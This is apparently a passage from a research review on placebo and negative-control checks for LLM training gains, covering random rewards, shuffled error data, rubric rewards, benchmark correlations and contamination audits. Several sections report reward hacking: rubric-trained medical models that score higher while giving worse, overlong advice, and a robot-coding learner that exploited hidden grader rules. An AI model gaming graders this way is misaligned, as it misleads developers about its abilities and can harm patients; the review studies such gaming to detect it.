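In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math problems with strings of random tokens. They trained a somewhat later copy of OLMo-2-7B, again with random rewards. In one condition, the string followed an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens.

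The model started at 20.5% on held-out problems. The best of 32 runs with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while none of the 32 runs without it went above 23% at any evaluation. Because both conditions had the same number of runs, the difference doesn't come from giving one of them more chances. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

No problem in the training prompts could have taught the model anything, so the instruction must have prompted behaviour the model already had, and the random updates sometimes strengthened it. That behaviour could be careful step-by-step reasoning, or only the habit of putting the answer on the marked line. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the instruction asked for both.

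Random rewards don't always help. Gupta and Joshi describe the information in a noisy reward with a single number:

- J = 1 − share of wrong solutions that earn a reward − share of correct solutions that earn none

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a fair coin toss has J = 0. One study in their survey reversed the rewards for a chosen share of the problems. With 40% reversed (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), the model did not learn. The study used a different algorithm and reversed all the rewards for each affected problem, and either difference might explain why uninformative rewards produced no gain.

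Gupta and Joshi regard the debate as open. The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which random updates sometimes strengthen useful behaviors a model already has, and familiar test problems and a weak starting prompt make the result look larger on Qwen2.5-Math. It is still unclear why some models respond to random rewards and others don't.

### Shuffled errors in code repair

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used mismatched data as the placebo in a study of self-repair, in which a model writes a program, sees it fail a test and tries again. Developers hope that training on past errors will improve self-repair. İşcan preregistered a test of whether the content of those errors matters for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model.

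The training changed the model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the original ones:

- new weights = W + 2·B·A

The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only the two much smaller matrices B and A. The real adapter trained on 1,964 examples, each with a task, a program that failed it and a description of the error. İşcan then made a placebo dataset by shuffling the error descriptions so that each came with the wrong task. An automated check confirmed that no description had kept its own task and that each type of error was exactly as common as before. The placebo adapter trained on the shuffled examples with the same settings and number of steps.

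İşcan tested the model with each of the two adapters and with no adapter on 40 programming tasks that were difficult for the model. Each version had four attempts per task. For the last two, it also received its own failed program and a genuine description of the error. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the visible tests.

The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo adapter. It solved one task only with the real adapter and three only with the placebo. İşcan's one-sided test assigns a p-value of 1.0 whenever the real adapter does no better than the placebo, so the reported value of 1.0 does not show that the two adapters were equally good.

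The study had little statistical power. The two adapters gave different results on only four tasks, and even if the real one had done better on all four, the p-value would have been 0.0625. A rough 95% interval for the difference, accounting only for variation between tasks, runs from −6 to +2 tasks. The four-task advantage that İşcan had set as the threshold therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. İşcan explicitly does not claim that the adapters are equivalent.

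İşcan would credit the error content only if the real adapter beat both the unmodified model and the placebo. It beat neither, so there was no gain over the unmodified model for the placebo to explain. İşcan verified that the adapter was active by showing that it changed the model's output and that switching it off restored the original output exactly. But the study had no positive control, such as an adapter already known to help on these tasks. The result may mean that error content doesn't help, or that this small model can't learn to use it from 1,964 examples.

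A second experiment put error information into the prompt instead of the weights. The model solved 10 tasks with prompts from a controller that kept learning from errors, 12 when the error facts in the prompt had no content, 8 when the facts came from another task, and 7 when the controller had stopped learning. The gap between the two placebos, empty facts and facts from another task, could mean that wrong facts are harmful in themselves, but the difference is only four tasks.

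İşcan also describes a faulty placebo from a pilot run. It removed the programming task along with the error facts, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan corrected this before the main experiment. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by reading a few real and placebo training examples side by side and checking that only the intended part differs.

### One generic rubric for every prompt

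For open-ended tasks, the nearest published comparison is an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The main method gives each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and uses a judge's scores as rewards. In the ablation, the judge scored every answer against one generic list, with criteria such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". The model trained on the generic list did worse than those trained on question-specific rubrics. The paper's explanation is that generic criteria don't cover each question's requirements and common mistakes.

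The result suggests that specific criteria added something, but the generic list is only a partial placebo. Judging whether an answer about kidney stones contains correct information requires knowledge of kidney stones, so the reward still depends on whether the advice is right. The comparison resembles a drug trial in which the control group receives an older drug that may also work.

The generic list also gave all its criteria equal weight, whereas the specific rubrics gave essential criteria more weight than optional ones. The best version of the method asked the judge for one overall rating instead of adding up the criteria. These changes may account for some of the difference in results. The generic list could also have steered the model away from the long answers that satisfy detailed rubrics, because it rewarded being concise.

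Training each question with another question's rubric would break the link between reward and answer quality more fully, but the model could end up learning nothing. If every answer about kidney stones scores zero on the asthma rubric, the rewards within the group are equal and GRPO makes no update. The placebo would then show no effect even if the training process itself matters. Shuffling the real rubric scores among the answers to the same question is a better placebo, because it keeps the size of the updates and removes only their connection with quality.

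### When the placebo gains as much as the real feedback

If the placebo model gains as much as the model trained on real feedback, the content of the feedback was not needed for the gain. The developer then can't cite the score as evidence that the answer key, error reports or rubrics were good. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends random-reward baselines as diagnostic controls, along with tests on several model families.

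The gain may still be a real improvement in performance. After training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 107 more of the 500 problems than before. That is useful to someone who wants those problems solved, whether the model learned new mathematics or only began to use a method it already knew. In the revised abstract, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards need not "reflect genuine capability improvements". Their claim is about what the model could already do before training, which its ordinary score had understated. A separate contamination audit is needed to determine whether any of the extra answers came from memory.

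A successful placebo also doesn't show that the real feedback had no effect. Correct rewards gained 29.1 points and random ones 21.4. The 7.7-point difference measures how much more correct rewards helped this model on this test. It doesn't mean that 21.4 of the 29.1 points came from the training process and only 7.7 from the answer key, because correct rewards may have improved the model's ordinary reasoning enough to solve some of the same problems that it solved after random rewards encouraged it to use Python. On a model with no useful habit to strengthen, the answer key might account for nearly all of the gain, as it seems to have done for OLMo2.

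A developer choosing a training method should also compare both arms with the simplest way of getting the same behaviour. Instructing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python gave 15.0 points of the 21.4-point gain without changing any weights.

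## Measuring the gain on unrelated tasks

An evaluator can also keep the training unchanged and test the model on tasks where the training should not have improved its performance. Suppose training raised a model's score for medical advice. The evaluator collects tenants' questions about leases and deposits, writes a rubric for each, and has the same judge grade the model's answers from before and after training. Medical knowledge doesn't help answer these questions, so if the tenancy score rises too, the training probably taught the model something else, such as a layout that the judge scores highly.

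Unlike with swapped rubrics, the judge grades each answer against a rubric for its own question. Scores therefore start well above zero, and the rubric items fit the question. The main difficulty is that the model may have become better at helping tenants. Training on medical advice could teach it to answer every part of a question or to ask for missing details, and both habits also help with questions about leases. In the formula for the specific effect, this real transfer is leakage (d), and it can be large.

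### Setting up the comparison

The unrelated task should share the target's answer format, length limit and grader but require different knowledge. A multiple-choice history test would be a poor control for the medical model, because more polished writing cannot raise the score.

The evaluator should write down before training which tasks ought to improve. Otherwise, they could easily call a gain on the tenancy questions "generalization" or a flat score "specific learning", and treat either result as support for the training. Testing many tasks also makes false positives more likely. If training has no effect on ten independent tasks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5% level.

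The two tasks have different questions, so the evaluator can't pair the scores prompt by prompt. In the earlier example, the target score rose by 0.12 and the placebo score by 0.05 on the same 200 prompts. If the 0.05 came from 200 tenancy questions instead, the specific effect with k = 1 would still be 0.07, but its 95% interval would widen from 0.03–0.11 to 0.01–0.13.

### Transfer or artefact?

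*Rubrics as Rewards* concludes from a gain on a multiple-choice test that the skills learned from rubrics generalize beyond rubric-based evaluation. Its science model was trained on rubric scores for about 20,000 open-ended prompts, then was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. If the other model scored 35%, for example, the difference would be about 2.5 points.

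GPQA-Diamond differed from the training data in format but not in subject, because the researchers had chosen training prompts to match its categories. The score depends on choosing the right option, so a judge's preference for polished writing can't explain the gain. But the result doesn't show whether the gain extends to subjects outside the training data.

Some of the gain could still come from stating answers more clearly. The instructions for writing the science rubrics called for a criterion on the final answer wherever a question needed a clear conclusion, and gave "The final answer is (B)" as an example. The evaluation limited this problem by having GPT-4o check any reply whose answer a program couldn't extract. Testing the same models on multiple-choice law or history questions would help separate the two explanations. If those scores rose as much as the science score, the model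 probably got better at answering multiple-choice questions.

In *Autorubric*, style and format were more central to the gain. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions. On 81 other prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. This gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the checkpoint. When a different judge graded new answers, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

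Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while problems remained on some criteria about content and facts. The researchers then ran IFEval, in which a program checks whether a model followed instructions about things like punctuation. Scores held steady or rose on eight of nine types of instruction, and rose most on punctuation, by 4.5 percentage points. But the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't establish that any improvement transferred.

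Whether the style gains are an artefact depends on the construct. If the developer wants a model that follows instructions, obeying a formatting request is part of the skill, and IFEval tests nearly the same skill with a different grader. If the developer claims the answers are better informed, the same gains are an artefact. To test that claim, an evaluator could rewrite both models' answers in the same format, then grade them only on the criteria about content.

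### Giving every model practice first

Some models score higher only because they are more familiar with a type of task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the task before testing it. They used reinforcement learning, first on one question with its correct answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, where they rewarded each reply that matched the model's most common answer.

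In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had practised, the lead almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, was an exception. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the practice is itself substantial training. Shao and colleagues had raised the same base model's MATH-500 score by 27 points by rewarding its most common answers, so the practice may have taught the base model much of what fine-tuning had taught the others. If so, the result shows that the base model could catch up quickly, but not that unfamiliarity with the format had been its only disadvantage.

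Memorizing the test questions seems unlikely to explain the gain. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH500 questions, accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

An evaluator could use this method on an unrelated task by letting the versions of the model from before and after training both practise it. If the gain remains, familiarity with the format is less likely to be the cause. The method needs short answers that a program can count, so it wouldn't work for tenancy advice.

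### Why scores on most benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Suppose we run 50 models on three tests, and their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | | |
| Law | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, after putting the scores on a common scale. Here this sum accounts for about 73% of the variation. Researchers call such a sum a general factor.

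The percentage can sound more impressive than it is. If n tests all correlate at r, then:

- share of variation on the first component = r + (1 − r)/n

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.6, the first principal component explains 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 73%, of the variance in their scores. It would still explain 33% if the tests were uncorrelated. With many tests, this share is close to the average correlation, so a large general factor mostly reflects the correlation between the scores.

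In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. (The benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average, for which the formula gives 70%.) They used each model's position on this component as its capabilities score, then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

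Ren and colleagues counted MT-Bench as a test of alignment with human preferences. Its scores correlated with the capabilities score at 0.787, which is higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise MT-Bench scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities.

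Later studies with more models also found that one or two dimensions dominate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found two main dimensions in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

Individual pairs of benchmarks can still be nearly unrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 15 correlations among six major benchmarks were positive, but the one between HumanEval (coding) and MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge) was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so this figure may be unreliable.

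### Ability or model size?

A general factor need not be one general ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models that researchers can test against the data. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest. In the other, a single ability g explains everything the benchmarks share:

- score on an item = that item's loading × g + error

The loading is how strongly the item depends on g. Neither model includes the AI system's parameter count, although larger systems tend to do better on almost everything.

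Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a factor calculated without regard to size often ends up standing in for size. His structured capabilities model has two steps, in outline:

- model size helps to predict each capability
- the capabilities predict the benchmark scores, apart from measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The model fitted better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked language model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than a method that ignores measurement error.

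This matters for a placebo check because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size. If mathematics and law scores correlate mainly because large models are good at both, the correlation gives no reason to expect mathematics training to improve legal answers.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed current evidence on how well benchmarks separate abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models whose size was public had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal.

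Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. They tested the other 48 for convergent and discriminant validity by comparing the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but mostly failed the discriminant one. Benchmarks for the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as well, with summarization as an exception. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this may be because the concepts are broad, not because the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" can mean several different things.

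They also analyzed individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, first with one ability score per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate score for each. The table shows how much the separate scores increased AUC, a measure of prediction quality where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
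| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A knowledge benchmark is no easier to tell apart from a reasoning benchmark than two reasoning benchmarks are from each other. Refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) are easy to tell apart, but largely because models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Over-refusal would therefore be a poor placebo task for refusal training, since the training is likely to make it worse.

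A benchmark's name can also be misleading. BBQ is a test of social bias that includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of poor reasoning or prejudice. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, interval 0.07 to 0.23). An evaluator who used BBQ as the unrelated task for reasoning training could see its score rise and mistake a real gain in reasoning for an artefact.

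Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor. Their models differ enormously in size, which by Kearns's argument would raise most correlations between capabilities. Their results show that current benchmarks rarely distinguish one capability from another when used to rank such a varied group. The results can't show whether training one model on reasoning would also improve its knowledge.

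### Why the format and grader should match

The same study supports choosing unrelated tasks that share the target's format and grader. Desai and colleagues tested whether rankings on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks agree more when two benchmarks share a concept or when they share a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match an answer key, and free text graded by a judge.

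Shared format had about twice the effect of shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When format was reduced to two categories, judge-graded benchmarks and all others, its coefficient rose to 0.526, and shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement. Existing benchmarks don't pair every concept with every format, so the analysis may not fully separate the two effects. Still, a placebo task with a different grader could easily miss whatever judge-graded tasks have in common.

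Answer-key scoring has artefacts of its own. On bAbI, one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues excluded, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. Several of the excluded benchmarks also cut replies off after 25 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation might never reach its answer. Training that only shortened a model's replies could raise its scores on all of these tasks.

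### What one course of training does to one model

Experiments on a single model give more direct evidence about transfer than correlations across models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using the same problems for both. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on six of their twelve tests.

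| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both raised the MATH500 score by about 25 points, and both raised the science score. But imitation lowered the coding score by 8 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 11. The IFEval score fell by 27 points with one method and barely changed with the other. A correlation across models gives a single number for mathematics and coding, so it couldn't have predicted both coding results.

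IFEval worked well as a negative control for reinforcement learning, which raised the IFEval score by 0.8 points and the mathematics score by 27. A general tendency to write answers that score well would probably have raised the IFEval score more.

The planning result is harder to believe. Mathematics training raised the ACPBench score by about 55 points, twice the gain on MATH500. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the starting score of 10.7% is below what guessing would give. The untrained model probably gave many answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so much of the gain may come from learning the answer format. HaluEval answers must also be yes or no, so the score of 2.3% after imitation training suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required format.

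This affects the summary figure that Huan and colleagues use, the Transferability Index:

- index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics

A relative gain is the change divided by the starting score, so tests with very low starting scores dominate the average. For reinforcement learning, the reported index for other reasoning tasks is 79.6, though recalculating it from the published scores gives about 84. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15, so transfer is still positive but much smaller than the reported index suggests. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms performance on other tasks less than imitation does, but that gains outside mathematics are limited.

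### Choosing tasks at increasing distance

Transfer and artefact would both produce a gain on a single unrelated task, so to tell them apart the evaluator needs several tasks that vary the skill and the format separately. For the model trained on medical advice, the evaluator might use these four tasks and expect the following gains.

| Task | If only medical knowledge improved | If only judge-pleasing style improved | If reasoning improved broadly |
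|---|---|---|---|
| New medical questions, rubric and judge | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Medical multiple choice | Gain | None | Gain |
| Tenancy advice, rubric and judge | None | Gain | Gain |
| Logic puzzles with an answer key | None | None | Gain |

The procedure is:

1. Decide what the training is supposed to improve, and which other tasks would benefit if it worked.
2. Choose at least two tasks for each row, so that one odd benchmark can't decide the result.
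3. Run the untrained model on all of them. Replace any task on which it scores near the floor or ceiling, or often gives answers that the grader can't read.
4. Write down the expected gain for each task and the largest gain that would count as none.
5. As a positive control, polish some of the untrained model's tenancy answers without changing their content, and check that the judge's scores rise.
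6. Test the model before and after training with the same prompts, length limits and grader versions.
7. Report every task separately, in percentage points with intervals, along with the share of unreadable answers before and after.

If the budget allows, the evaluator can also run a copy trained with shuffled rewards on the same tasks.

Real results will usually be mixed. Suppose the gains are 12 points on new medical questions, 6 on medical multiple choice, 5 on tenancy advice and 0 on logic puzzles. If the share of readable answers stayed the same, the multiple-choice gain suggests that medical knowledge improved, because style can't raise a multiple-choice score. The lack of gain on logic puzzles is evidence against a broad improvement in reasoning.

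The 5-point gain on tenancy advice could still come from style or from a useful habit, such as answering every part of the question. To find out, the evaluator could put the old and new tenancy answers into the same layout and ask a housing lawyer to compare them without knowing which is which. If the lawyer prefers the new answers for their content, at least some of the gain is real transfer, and subtracting all 5 points from the medical gain would understate what the training achieved.

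## Gains that pass the check without being real improvements

A placebo check can only remove an artefact that raises both scores. If training taught the medical model a trick that works on medical rubrics and nowhere else, the placebo score stays flat, and the whole gain counts as specific to the target. The specific effect t therefore has two parts:

- t = r + s

Here r is the real improvement and s is an artefact that affects only the target. The check estimates r + s, and a better estimate of k or d won't separate the two.

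Suppose the rubric for a question about kidney stones has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine award points for facts, such as the types of stone, and one for telling a patient with a fever to go to hospital at once. Before training, the model gives the hospital advice and four of the facts, and scores 0.5. After training, it gives eight facts but omits the hospital advice, and scores 0.8. Its answers to legal questions score 0.5 on a legal rubric both times, because knowing what earns points on medical rubrics doesn't help with legal questions. The check therefore shows a specific effect of 0.30, even though the new answer is worse for a patient with an infected kidney.

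### When a rubric mostly rewards facts

Something like this seems to have happened in the medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, even with the better training judge. The trained model scored higher on criteria that reward content (27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly lower on those that penalize faults (51.6% to 49.6%).

Three strong language models judged quality without the rubric. They saw each question with the trained and untrained models' answers, in both orders, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and then overall. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

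| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings aren't neutral either, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, so its lower mark for correctness may partly reflect length. Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims. No clinician compared the answers.

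The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where faults carry 22.5% of the rubric weight instead of 8.6%, and the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not grade the answers against other questions' rubrics, but their breakdown of the criteria suggests that most of the gain would probably have passed this check. About three quarters of it came from criteria that required particular facts or topics, which would earn little on another question's rubric. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Swapped rubrics would probably have detected this gain, because such advice fits many medical questions, but disclaimers carry little weight and account for only about a fifth of the total gain.

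### Criteria the training never used

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the same problem with a second set of criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then gave it two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a small set of criteria that practising doctors wrote about the main decision, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

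Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The same language model scored both measures, so a difference between judges can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with individual doctors' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. It did worse on the criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

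The researchers traced part of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by stating easy facts. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

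They then retrained the model with the same criteria, word for word, but grouped them and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. Appropriateness ended at 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. This doesn't rule out length as a cause, because the original trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, and the shortened ones were still more than twice as long.

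Hidden criteria need to measure something that the training rubric leaves out or underweights, such as whether the most urgent advice comes first. Training had not used the coverage criteria, but they were similar in kind to the training rubrics, so the gain carried over to them. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.316, in the run where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

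*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also ran comparisons without a rubric in four domains. The table shows the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, which model wins depends entirely on the judge, but in writing both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. However, a judge without a rubric may prefer polished prose, the kind of artefact placebo checks were designed to catch. An evaluator needs the placebo check to rule out polish and the comparison without a rubric to find faults the rubric ignores.

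### Robots that could read the grading code

A model can also learn the grader's rules directly. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that controls simulated robots by writing code. After each batch of attempts, a second agent, the learner, revised a library of reusable skills and notes. In one condition, the learner saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also read the program that decides success and saw scores for each stage.

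On 16 of the 25 tasks, the program's criteria did not match the instruction. One of these tasks required the robot to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, although this was not in the instruction. Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria for the 16 tasks to check only what was in the instruction, then judged the same recorded attempts by both the original and rewritten criteria.

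| Tasks and criteria | Learner saw only success | Learner read the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose criteria matched the instruction | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 other tasks, original criteria | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same attempts, rewritten criteria | 47.2% | 45.0% |

On tasks whose criteria did not match the instruction, libraries built with access to the criteria scored nearly 24 points higher than those built without it. This lead disappeared when the criteria were rewritten to follow the instruction, a drop of 25.9 points (interval 4.7 to 54.4). On the button task, the library built with access to the criteria passed all 20 tests under the original criteria and none under the rewritten ones.

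The researchers also let the learner read the rewritten criteria for ten tasks. The resulting library succeeded in 65.0% of attempts under those criteria but in only 13.5% under the original ones. Much of this drop is unsurprising because the original criteria include rules that were not used to build the library.

An unrelated-task check would have missed the problem, which became visible only when the criteria were rewritten. Exposure gave a lead of 14.2 points across the original 25 tasks but no lead on ten new ones, where a library distilled from the exposed learner's work solved 71 of 200 attempts, compared with 80 for the success-only library and 65 for no library. An evaluator would expect the same pattern from a genuine, task-specific skill.

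The main weakness is that Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria themselves. They checked by hand every attempt whose verdict changed and found no mistakes in the new verdicts, but they recommend an independent review. Some of what the exposed learner found may also be useful to a user who wants those unstated rules followed, but that user should put the rules in the instruction, where both learners could use them.

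### Grading rules missing from the prompt

In the robot study, the learner read the grading code on purpose, but a document added to a prompt can also disclose a grading rule unintentionally. SkillsBench runs each task with and without written skills (folders of instructions and scripts) to measure how much they help coding agents. Zhang and Long (2026) compared the prompts, skills, solutions and grading code of the benchmark's tasks in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and found three tasks where the skill supplied a rule or definition that the grader relied on but the prompt left out.

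One task is to calculate a distance between points on a map, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The prompt doesn't specify a map projection, but the skill specifies the one used to calculate the grader's answer. For the same earthquake, that projection gives 3,878 km, while the distance along the earth's surface is 3,553 km. Zhang and Long ran both results through the grader, and only the projected distance passed.

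Another task requires spreadsheet formulas, but the grader reads only stored results, so it treats a formula as empty until a program has calculated it. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. A workbook without stored results passed three of the six tests, while one with the same formulas and stored results passed all six. The third task is about floods but doesn't define what counts as one, and the evidence for this case comes only from reading the code.

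Skills raised scores on these three tasks by an average of 74.6 percentage points, compared with 18.7 across all 83 tasks with data. Without the three, the average is 16.1. Even if the missing rules explained the entire gain on these three tasks, they would account for only about 3.3 of the 18.7 points. The true share is unknown because the skills also contain ordinary guidance, and Zhang and Long did not rerun any agents with corrected prompts. They also did not examine every task with a large gain.

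As with SkillCenter, comparing the skill with an irrelevant document would not show whether the skill helped only by disclosing a grading rule. The evaluator can test this by stating the rule in the prompt in every condition and measuring how much of the gain remains. If disclosure explains most of a 75-point gain on these tasks, a few runs per condition should be enough to show it.

A different claim about the same data failed a placebo check. Some researchers propose withholding skills when an agent already does well without them, and a simple rule of this kind seemed to add 2.9 points on the recorded runs. Zhang and Long shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels within each task and agent, which removes any effect of skills. The rule then appeared to add 4.5 points.

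The apparent gain comes from luck in small samples. An agent that passes 70% of the time with or without a skill will pass all three of its runs without the skill about 34% of the time. The rule then withholds the skill and counts those same lucky runs as a score of 100%. On runs not used in the decision, the rule added only 0.1 points (interval −0.7 to 0.9). Shuffling exposed this artefact because the artefact persists when skills have no effect. The missing grading rules depend on the skill's content, so shuffling removes their effect too.

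### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, one proposed explanation for gains from random rewards, can also produce a false gain on the target test alone. A model that has memorized the questions on a mathematics test will score higher on that test without getting better at mathematics, and its score on a law test will not change.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) look for contamination by rewording published questions. Each question gets two new versions with the same numbers, facts and answer. The public-form advantage is the model's accuracy on the published wording minus its average accuracy on the new versions. A model that gets 72% right on the published wording and 70.5% on the new versions has an advantage of 1.5 points.

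The new wording may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. To estimate this, Opoku and Banahene wrote a private bank of questions that no model could have seen. Each has a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewordings. Then:

- advantage from exposure = gap on the benchmark − gap on the private bank, give or take ρ

The allowance ρ covers the chance that rewording makes benchmark questions harder by a different amount than private ones. Its main value, 0.02, was chosen before the audit. OLMo-2-7B had the 1.5-point advantage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its gap on the private bank was 1.7 points, so the estimated advantage from exposure is about zero.

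Placebo labels check the scoring code. After collecting the answers, the program picks one version of a private question at random and treats it as the published one. The gap is the score on that version minus the average score on the others. If a model gets the first and third versions right and the second wrong, the three possible gaps are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. These average to zero, as they would for any set of answers, so any other average means a programming error. An average of zero gives no evidence about contamination or about whether the rewordings are equally difficult.

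### What the audit detected

To see whether the method detects known exposure, Opoku and Banahene trained small models on four kinds of data:

- unrelated instructions
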